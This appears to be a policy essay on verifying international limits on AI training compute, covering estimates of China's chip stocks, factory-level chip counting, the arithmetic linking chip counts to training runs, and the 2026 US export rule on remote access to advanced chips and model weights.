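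ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese customers remotely use about 1 million H100-equivalents in other countries, bringing their total to 2.8 million. A national account should leave out the chips abroad, because the countries where they are located would count them.

A second ChinaTalk article started from the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The close agreement is encouraging, but it may be partly luck because both methods have wide margins of error.

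Monitors who want to rule out a prohibited training run need the highest plausible estimate of a country's computing capacity, and published figures on China tend to be too low for this purpose. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its database of chip owners, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on Chinese computing capacity as lower-bound estimates.

Legal imports could also change quickly. A January 2026 US rule could allow the sale of up to one million H200-class chips to China, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so full use of the rule would more than triple the legal-import line. But a licence doesn't show that the chips were shipped. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, Tom's Hardware reports.

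### Chips that never cross a border

Domestic production is already the largest source of chips in the count, and Huawei makes more than three-quarters of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's running total for all Chinese makers. Other companies are expanding too. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, although Tom's Hardware notes that this target depends on scarce factory capacity and memory.

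Huawei's output is still less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's by computing power. The gap matters a great deal for commercial competition but much less for a training limit, because a country can break the limit with a small fraction of Nvidia's output.

Until recently, many Chinese chips could be traced through imports of their parts. An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with fast memory that supplies them with data. Investigators who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million foreign memory stacks before US restrictions took effect, according to Epoch AI. A 910C needs eight of these stacks, so a monitor with the import records could have calculated that the stockpile was enough for at most 1.6 million chips.

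Customs records are becoming less useful for counting Chinese chips as the supply of foreign parts runs out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign memory in 2026, and its estimates imply that about two-thirds of the year's Ascend chips could contain only Chinese-made memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, predicted in September 2025 that the stock of TSMC dies would last no more than nine months. Chips that Chinese factories make entirely from Chinese parts for domestic data centres leave no customs record.

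Monitors would therefore have to count chips at the factories. A chip factory processes thin discs of silicon called wafers, each of which holds many dies, and some of the dies turn out defective. The share that work is the yield:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ logic dies per chip

Inspectors could count wafers fairly easily, but the factory knows its yield much better than they do. A factory that makes enough good dies for 1.5 million chips at a yield of 50 per cent could report a yield of 45 per cent and hide enough dies for 150,000 chips among the supposed rejects. Inspectors would have to test rejected dies or see them destroyed.

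Counting memory provides a second check, because a maker cannot finish more chips than it has memory for. This should work well for high-bandwidth memory, a specialised product with few makers in China. It would work less well for the Ascend 950PR, which accounts for half of Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. That chip probably uses more ordinary memory, so a factory could claim that any missing memory had gone into other products.

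A wafer count alone would not give the number of AI chips, because the same factories also make other chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, produces smartphone processors with the same family of processes. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. Monitors would also need to cover the factories that Huawei is building for itself.

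SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. This slow production would give inspectors who saw an unexpected batch of wafers months to ask where the chips were going.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips through their narrow supply chain is more reliable than hoping to discover secret data centres. Monitors would first locate the chips, at the factory or by inspecting declared stocks, and then keep them under observation. But factory monitoring covers only future production, so it would not reveal chips that a country had made or smuggled in before the monitors arrived.

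### From chips to the largest possible run

To convert the count into a training run, take the same chip speed and 40 per cent of peak as in the opening example, but a running time of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in one proposed treaty, then needs about 290 chips, which would fit in 37 eight-chip servers. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 145,000 chips. The largest runs had probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

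By the same arithmetic, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's sum could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, 12 times the compute of the larger run. This is a generous upper limit, because it assumes that all the chips work on the same run and are suitable for training, which many are not. The Ascend 950PR is designed for part of inference, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI writes that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's after failing to complete a run, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

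Monitors should still include such chips, because a calculation that left them out would be wrong as soon as Huawei's software improved. They should also include chips at scattered sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could share a large training run, and that someone trying to hide a run would have good reason to divide it up. The larger run would take 29 such groups.

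The calculation is most useful for a country with few chips. A country with 50,000 H100-equivalents could perform at most 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days under these assumptions, so it could not complete the larger run in that time.

A chip count also shows how much a gap in the records matters. The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's inventory were mostly newer models, and Epoch AI estimates their combined computing power at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them had been used for one training run, they could have reached 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 130 days. That is a good reason to look for the chips, but not evidence that such a run took place.

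Even a perfect account of a country's chips could not show whether it had carried out a prohibited training run. Two countries with 1.8 million chips each would have identical accounts even if only one had carried out such a run. Unlike Iraq's growth medium, chips are not used up, so the same 290 could complete three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a year.

A training run uses up time on the chips. The smaller run takes about 700,000 chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of "compute accounting" in which a data centre records its jobs, lets others check the records, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This resembles a material balance, but the figures have to come from inside the data centre. They would also have to be very precise, because China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents provide almost 16 billion chip-hours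 a year, and the smaller run would take less than one in every 20,000.

### How accurate the count would have to be

The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips differ by 1.31 million H100-equivalents. That difference is about 4,500 times the number of chips in the 10²⁴ run and nine times the number in the larger run.

Ending smuggling would not solve the problem, because even the estimate of China's legal imports, the most reliable item in the account, has a range 175,000 chips wide. That many chips would be enough for the larger training run once or the smaller one 600 times. The range for domestic production is three times as wide.

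Outsiders made these estimates, and monitors with access to factories, sales records and data centres should be able to do much better. To rule out a hidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, they could miss almost 145,000 chips, or 8 per cent of the 1.8 million. That seems achievable, although nobody has tried it. To rule out the smaller run, they could miss no more than one chip in about 6,000, a limit that a few unreported servers at each of a dozen companies would exceed.

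A national account is therefore much better suited to verifying a high training limit than a low one. With a low limit, monitors would have to rely mainly on other evidence and could use the account only to look for large discrepancies.

### Longer runs and faster arithmetic

The figures of 290 and 145,000 chips depend on assumptions that a party trying to break the limit could change. The table varies them.

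| Assumptions | Chips for 10²⁴ FLOP | Chips for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days at 40 per cent of peak | 290 | 145,000 |
| 100 days at 20 per cent | 580 | 290,000 |
| 100 days at 60 per cent | 190 | 96,000 |
| One year at 40 per cent | 80 | 40,000 |
| 100 days at 40 per cent, 8-bit arithmetic | 145 | 72,000 |
| One year at 40 per cent, 8-bit arithmetic | 40 | 20,000 |

The country with 50,000 chips could not complete the larger run in 100 days, but it could in 290. An account of chips can therefore rule out a run only within a stated period, and a violator willing to take longer needs fewer chips. However, a longer run gives inspectors more time to find it, and the developer risks finishing with an outdated model.

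The last two rows concern the format a chip stores numbers in. The calculations so far use the chip's speed with 16-bit numbers. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and some developers now do much of their training in 8-bit formats. An agreement would have to define which operations count towards the limit, and monitors should calculate with the fastest format that developers can use for training.

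### When training needs fewer chips each year

Governments would presumably limit the size of training runs because they worry about what the resulting models could do. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 145,000 chips to train today will take about 48,000 next year and 5,400 in three years.

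A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would still need 290 chips, but it would produce a more capable model than before. To keep excluding the same models, the parties would have to lower the limit repeatedly, and monitors would have to find ever smaller groups of missing chips. If a single consumer graphics chip were eventually enough to train a dangerous model, governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

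How soon that might happen depends on a rate that researchers have found hard to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold reduction per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The International AI Safety Report's figure of two to six times a year seems to come from the same study, so it is not independent support.

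*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) took a more direct approach and looked for newer models that matched older ones with less training computation. The computation needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because there was so little data. The table below applies some of these rates to a model that needs 145,000 chips today.

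| Yearly reduction in computation | Chips after one year | Chips after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (low end, Ho and colleagues) | 81,000 | 25,000 |
| 2.7 times (their central estimate) | 54,000 | 7,400 |
| 3 times | 48,000 | 5,400 |
| 6.3 times (high end) | 23,000 | 570 |
| 10 times (median of the direct comparisons) | 14,500 | 145 |

After three years, the highest and lowest rates in the table give results that differ by a factor of more than 170. *The Closing Window* cites estimates as high as 60 times a year, at which a single chip would be enough after three years. Assuming that such a pace could last that long would be rash, but with estimates this far apart, parties to an agreement could not set a schedule for lowering the limit and expect it to stay right.

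There is also some evidence that small runs benefit much less than large ones from better algorithms (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress may have cut the computation needed by a factor of only 20, or about 1.35 a year. Most of the measured gains for large runs came from a single change, when developers replaced an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind current language models. If future progress also depends on rare changes like this, it may be slow for years and then jump.

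This offers limited reassurance about a treaty with a low ceiling, since 10²⁴ FLOP is 100 million times larger than those tiny runs. A limit could also change what researchers work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers with fixed computing power might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent now. Past progress came largely from companies that could keep buying chips, so it may be a poor guide to progress under a treaty.

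Developers also differ in how efficiently they use computation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that one developer may need up to 61 times as much computation as another to reach the same capability. At that extreme, a model that took one company 145,000 chips would take a more efficient rival about 2,400. A chip count doesn't show which methods a developer knows, so monitors would have to assume that a violator had the best ones.

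The number of chips to keep track of is also growing. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has increased about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China's stock grew at that pace, it would reach 4.5 million H100-equivalents in a year. If the computing power needed to train a given model also fell threefold in that year, a model that now takes 8 per cent of the stock would take about 1 per cent, and monitors would have to count far more accurately to rule it out. The parties could slow the growth of the stock by also limiting how many chips they make, which inspectors at the factories would be well placed to check.

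## Rented computing power and the US rule of November 2026

A national chip account lists the chips located in a country, so it does not show who uses them. A data centre in Malaysia can rent its machines to a company in Shanghai, which trains a model on chips it never bought or imported. Using chips in someone else's data centre over a network is called remote access.

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for some of these arrangements. Earlier US controls mostly dealt with where chips went and who received them. The new rule also applies to what some foreign data centres do with chips that have already arrived.

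### How a company trains on chips abroad

Suppose the Shanghai company rents 2,000 H100s for 90 days. The data centre's staff set aside the machines and create accounts for the company's engineers. The engineers upload their program and training data, start the run and follow it from their own office. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the run performs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The engineers then download the weights, and the data centre rents the chips to somebody else.

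Malaysian customs has an accurate record of the chips, with the data centre as the buyer. Chinese customs has no record, because no goods entered China. The data centre and its customer hold the contract and the account logs, which show who used the machines. A bank may see a payment for computing services, but the payment could look the same whether the customer trained a model or ran an online shop.

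Chinese companies, including Megaspeed's customer Alibaba, have rented chips abroad on a large scale. Import figures reflect some of this demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as Washington tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but renting was simpler and appeared to be legal.

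### Why earlier rules missed rentals

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, widened its year-old restrictions on chip exports to cover Chinese companies' operations in other countries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the licence requirement for those operations to 17 November 2023. From then on, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to receive the chips, but a Singaporean company could receive them without one and rent them to the subsidiary.

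The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not make clear whether renting chips to such an entity counted. Older BIS advice suggested that it did not. BIS had said that the export regulations did not apply to cloud services because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology, as the law firm WilmerHale recounts in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

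According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS created a scheme in 2024 that let approved foreign data centres receive chips more quickly but could require them to provide detailed information about their customers. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power to train models, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

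A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China deals with rentals more directly. It requires recipients of approved chips to screen their customers to keep out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). If a recipient plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also give BIS a detailed list of the remote users, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), another law firm. On paper, BIS would therefore learn more about who rents H200 chips in China than about who rents them in Malaysia.

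### Who needs a licence

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains the new rule. Its central provision is an end-use control, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations.

Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through its Singapore subsidiary. BIS decides on applications case by case.

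TPP stands for total processing performance, the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H100's higher speed with 8-bit numbers therefore gives it about the same score in either format. National Law Review gives its TPP as 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips, so the threshold is:

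12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

With the newer B200, 334 chips, or less than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, are enough to exceed the threshold. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s draw only about half a megawatt, not counting cooling and other equipment.

### How large a run fits below the threshold

Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 gives the speed with 16-bit numbers: 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second. At 40 per cent of that peak for 100 days, the chips perform:

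7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A covered company could therefore rent slightly less than the threshold and complete two runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in one proposed treaty, within 100 days. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 50 years. If the parties to a training limit copied this threshold, they would learn of the largest rented runs, but the threshold would be too high to enforce the proposed treaty's ceiling.

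The threshold also applies to the computing power available at one time, whereas a training limit applies to the total used over a run. A data centre could rent 750 H100s to a Chinese company for a year, enough for about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without reaching the threshold. Renting the same company 10,000 H100s for one day would exceed it, although the company could perform only about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. To check a limit on total FLOP, monitors would also need to know how long each customer used the chips.

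Operators cannot stay below the threshold simply by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers". These share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and the link can be purely digital. Operators may still have some room to rearrange their networks. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest.

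A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators and connect the chips itself for a single run. It is unclear whether this would make the five data centres "linked", and each operator might see only its own part of the job. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, and they would need more than 1,300 unlinked sites to use that many without any data centre exceeding the threshold.

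### Checking the customer's customers

Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter can have knowledge without being certain that a data centre will serve a covered company. The rule also makes it risky for exporters not to ask, because to show that they lack knowledge, they have to obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. BIS intends the ownership question to stop companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or creating spin-offs.

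If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The UN's presumption about undeclared goods in Iraq worked similarly. In both cases, the authorities do not have to prove how someone intended to use equipment if that person has withheld information about it.

Suppose a server maker wants to sell to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. It asks for the checks the data centre has done on its customers and learns that the largest customer is a Singapore start-up. The data centre has a copy of the start-up's share register, which lists two Singaporean owners. If the owners are fronts for a Chinese company, the register will not show it, and the server maker can probably ship the servers in good faith.

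The rule also applies to indirect access, so the Chinese company's use of the chips through the start-up would still count towards the threshold, but that use would be hard to detect. The start-up wants the chips, the data centre wants a tenant and the server maker wants the sale, so everyone collecting the information has a reason not to investigate closely. BIS can ask the server maker for the file, but the share register in it may be as misleading as the leases that prosecutors say helped Company-1 pass its checks.

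Still, the checks create records that might not otherwise exist. If BIS later learns from an informant that the start-up was a front, it can find out what the data centre asked and what the start-up answered. As in Iraq, a false answer gives investigators a specific claim to disprove.

### Changes of use after delivery

Section 744.24 also covers a change of use after delivery, like the one in the opening example. If a data centre that has served only Malaysian customers starts providing more than 12 million TPP to covered companies, BIS treats the change as an "in-country transfer" and requires a licence for it, even though the chips stay in their racks.

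The person who has the chips must obtain this licence. WilmerHale notes that this can be an operator who played no part in importing them, and that foreign data centres run by US companies are not exempt. Exporters must also warn recipients that a later change of use may require a licence, according to a separate summary in National Law Review (2026).

This extends the legal duty well beyond the day of delivery, but BIS still has to find out about the change. Operators will face new questions when they next buy chips, though one that has enough for several years may not hear from an exporter again.

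Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to covered companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". The transition seems intended to let existing services continue during those 90 days. If so, a covered company that was already renting 10,000 H100s could complete the entire 90-day run in the opening example before the deadline.

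### What the rule requires anyone to know about the computation

In most cases, the threshold does not depend on what the chips compute. A covered company that rents 1,000 H100s exceeds it whether the company trains a language model, answers users' questions or forecasts the weather. BIS says it wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models, so it does not need to distinguish between them. A training limit would require that distinction, because the same rental could be used for lawful inference or a prohibited training run.

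The type of work does matter when a customer acts for somebody else. The rule requires a licence when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models for covered companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A Singaporean company with only Singaporean owners could therefore bring a data centre under the rule by renting 2,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Beijing. Checking who owns the company would not reveal this, so the data centre's operator would have to ask what the company was making and for whom. The answer would be in the company's contract with its client. Complete chip logs might show a training run but not who ordered it.

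The other case is an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and it must not generate new content. Anyone relying on the exemption must file a report with BIS.

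Here the legality of the rental depends on what the chips compute. Suppose a Chinese online retailer rents 5,000 H100s in Thailand for its recommendations and trains a language model on them at night. The retailer's name, the number of chips and the electricity bill could all be consistent with the exemption. A report filed at the start would not mention the night-time training, and an inspector who examined the software during the day could miss it. To check that the retailer uses the chips "exclusively" for recommendations, someone would have to monitor the jobs continuously or examine logs that neither the retailer nor the data centre could alter.

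### The 2024 proposal to report training runs

The US government had earlier considered requiring reports on training itself. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers report to it when a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model that might be useful for malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have had to verify their foreign customers' identities. The proposal followed an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023.

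A report would have included the estimated number of operations in the run, its expected start and end dates, and the customer's security practices. Until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria, the executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and covered only runs on a very large cluster at a single site.

| | 2024 proposal | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | US cloud providers, with related duties for foreign resellers | exporters, and whoever has the chips abroad |
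| Which customers | any foreign person | companies from Macau and arms-embargoed countries |
| What counts | total operations in a training run | computing power available at one time |
| What the government receives | a report on the run | a licence application |
| Data centres in the United States | covered | not covered |

The 2024 proposal was closer to what monitors of a training limit would need, because it dealt with individual runs and their total size. However, its threshold of 10²⁶ operations was nearly 40 times the size of a run that 758 H100s can complete in 100 days. The proposal also relied on US cloud providers for reports, so a Malaysian company that bought its own Nvidia servers and rented them to a Chinese developer would generally not have had to report anything.

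Section 744.24 covers the Malaysian company but not a data centre in Virginia. National Law Review explains that chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the new provision does not cover a Chinese company's rental of them. The US government can regulate domestic data centres in other ways, but this rule does not give it a list of their foreign customers.

The Commerce Department had not finalised the 2024 proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule uses licences and customer checks instead of reports on training runs.

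Even under the proposal, a provider would have had to estimate how many operations a customer planned. It could calculate an upper limit from the number of chips and the length of the rental, as in the examples above, but it would often have to ask the customer whether the work was training. A customer who expected a truthful answer to cause trouble could describe a long training run as inference or split the run among several providers.

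### Licences for five more countries

The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips, whatever their use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. BIS can add other countries to this list. When it decides on an application, it considers the effect on US security and how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with US investigators.

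Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States do not need this licence if the supplier reports the transactions to BIS every month. The reports name the parties, their parent companies and any additional end users, and give the product, quantity, TPP and date. This gives BIS good trade data within weeks. But the list of required details in National Law Review does not include any description of the work the chips do, or serial numbers, which would help an inspector match a server to its papers.

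The rule also restores some older licence requirements for other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that exports to the United Arab Emirates need a licence too, except for transactions involving only preapproved companies.

A Chinese company could avoid buying or renting Nvidia's chips by designing its own and having a foreign factory make them. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were for data centres unless the factory or a packaging company could show otherwise. The new rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a restricted country. These controls affect who can obtain new chips, so they could help monitors keep a chip account up to date. The rule also removes the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which an exporter can send abroad without shipping any hardware.

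### The government's case

BIS (2026) argues that companies should not be able to get around restrictions on buying chips by renting the same chips in a third country. It warns that the rented computing power could help a foreign military develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. It calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones.

This argument is strong for training. The Shanghai company in the first example gets the same weights from 2,000 rented H100s as from 2,000 of its own, so a restriction that covers purchases but not rentals mainly changes who owns the data centre. Renting even has advantages for a developer who needs the chips for only three months.

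US policy on purchases makes the argument harder to apply consistently. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data reported by Reuters. The companies may not have received the chips, but BIS evidently does not regard every Chinese purchase as unacceptable. Its best answer is that licensing lets officials examine each purchase, and that they could not examine rentals in the same way without the new rule. That is a reason to require an application, but not a basis for deciding which rentals to allow.

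### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the power to control exports of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale questions whether that power covers every part of the new rule. A Malaysian company that rents computing time to a Chinese one is providing a service, and BIS used to say that the regulations did not cover such services.

The strongest reply is that BIS is controlling the chips. It has long required licences for goods when an exporter knows that the buyer will use them for a prohibited purpose, and the seller of a server is plainly exporting goods. The argument is weaker when a foreign operator bought the chips lawfully and has since changed only its customers. BIS still has some basis for its position, because the regulations already define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country.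 A court would have to decide whether renting out computing time fits that definition.

BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS's support for the bill does not settle whether it already had this power. Critics can reasonably ask why it wanted a new law if it did, but agencies sometimes seek legislation to remove doubt about a power they believe they have.

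BIS now says that the 2023 rule already required a licence when a covered company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its total computing power. Many companies had understood the old rule to allow such rentals, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier rentals "contestable".

The two tests can give different results. A data centre that rents all of its 600 H100s to a Chinese company stays below 12 million TPP but fails the older test as BIS now reads it. A data centre that rents 4,000 of its 10,000 H100s to the same company passes the older test but exceeds the new threshold. An operator therefore needs to know both how much computing power its covered customers use and what share of the total this is.

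BIS says companies that broke the 2023 rule should disclose it voluntarily. This could produce useful information about past rentals. It could also discourage honest answers to the new customer checks, because a data centre that names its long-standing Chinese tenant to a server maker may be providing evidence against itself.

### Enforcement in other countries

Most of the evidence about a rental is in the country where the data centre operates. BIS can demand records from a US server maker, but it generally needs the local government's help to search a data centre in Malaysia or question its staff. The operator may not have broken any Malaysian law by renting chips to a Chinese company, so local police may have no reason to investigate.

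An inspection of rented computing power would also have to go further than those in the smuggling cases, where an honest inspector could learn a great deal by opening boxes and switching on servers. In a rental case, every server may be present and working, so the inspector needs the customer accounts, the contracts behind them and records of which customer had which chips. Some of those contracts may belong to intermediaries in other countries.

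Host governments could collect some of this information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These figures could show that a data centre has undeclared chips or lacks the power to run those it bought, but they would not identify its tenants.

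To encourage cooperation, BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It threatens them with import restrictions and tighter licensing, and may put the companies and individuals involved on its trade blacklist. The threat to cut off supplies should work best on operators who plan to expand or to replace their chips regularly, and less well on those who need no more US chips or can buy Chinese ones.

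## Controlling transfers of model weights and technical data

The Shanghai company that trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia then downloaded the weights. Officials could have seen the chips arrive, but the weights left the country as a file.

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters (another word for its weights) and stores each one as a single byte. The file is a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a 10-gigabit connection, an ordinary speed for a data centre, sending it takes:

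8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The transfer leaves no customs record. The companies that run the network may notice the traffic, but it is probably encrypted, and a terabyte is only as much data as about 140 hours of high-quality video. Someone could also carry the file across the border on a pocket-sized drive.

### How export law treats files and conversations

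Governments have long restricted some transfers that involve no physical items, which lawyers call intangible transfers, because a good drawing of a missile part can be as useful as the part. Many control lists therefore include technical data, such as the Australia Group's lists for chemical and biological equipment. The US rules are among the most detailed.

Under those rules, emailing a controlled design abroad is an export, and so is letting a colleague in another country open it on a shared server. But a company can generally send an end-to-end encrypted file through foreign networks without this counting as an export, because nobody there can read it. Giving a foreign recipient the key counts as giving them the contents.

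An export can also happen inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen without permanent US residence, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". Americans also need a licence to help certain foreign weapons programmes, even if they send no controlled item and only answer questions.

Published information is mostly exempt. Once anyone can obtain a design without restriction, the export regulations generally stop applying to it.

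These controls rely heavily on the person making the transfer to recognise that it needs a licence and apply for one. If the manager never considers the engineer's citizenship, officials are unlikely to hear about the meeting.

### The US control on model weights

The most direct attempt to apply these rules to AI models was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which is better known for limiting chip exports. The rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models anywhere in the world.

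The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations whose developers had not published the weights. A training run of that size takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. BIS used computation as a stand-in for ability because larger runs generally produce more capable models, and it promised to consider better measures if they appeared. It chose not to set a lower threshold because companies already stored smaller models around the world and foreign developers offered smaller models of their own.

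BIS would normally refuse a licence unless the recipient was based in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies from those places could keep weights in most other countries without a licence if they met security conditions. BIS said it was this strict because a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep the model's full abilities permanently and pass on copies.

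The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. This would have been hard to enforce, because an investigator could not have told from a weight file which chips were used in training and would have needed the data centre's records.

BIS allowed several kinds of foreign access to covered models. Foreign customers could use a covered model over the internet, as long as the weights stayed where they were. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country from the deemed-export requirement. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a Californian AI company could therefore have worked with the weights without a licence.

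### Open weights and a moving threshold

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and BIS did not control these. In January 2025 it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in open release. Small companies had built translation software on open models, for instance, and independent researchers could examine the models for dangers. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

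The exemption also covered a closed model if training it had taken less computation than would be needed to train a model as capable as the best open one. The reasoning was that nobody would steal a model when they could download a better one. But this meant that the threshold would rise whenever anyone, including a foreign developer over whom BIS had no influence, published a sufficiently strong model. Exporters could also decide for themselves whether their models qualified.

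People who download an open model often train it further for a particular job. The rule allowed them to add 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 per cent of the computation needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher, without bringing the resulting model under the control. Even 2 × 10²⁵ operations is a lot of training, since it would take about 5,800 H100s running for 100 days.

### Where the rule came close to limiting training

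Two provisions dealt with training directly. The first was a warning to US cloud providers. If a customer from outside the partner countries wanted help training a covered model, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that this effectively restricted cloud services for Chinese AI developers. Unlike the November 2026 rule, the warning would have applied to data centres inside the United States.

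The second applied to companies that BIS had approved to receive large numbers of chips abroad. They could not train a covered model outside the partner countries without permission. They also had to log how people used their systems, keep compliance records for five years and let BIS audit their facilities.

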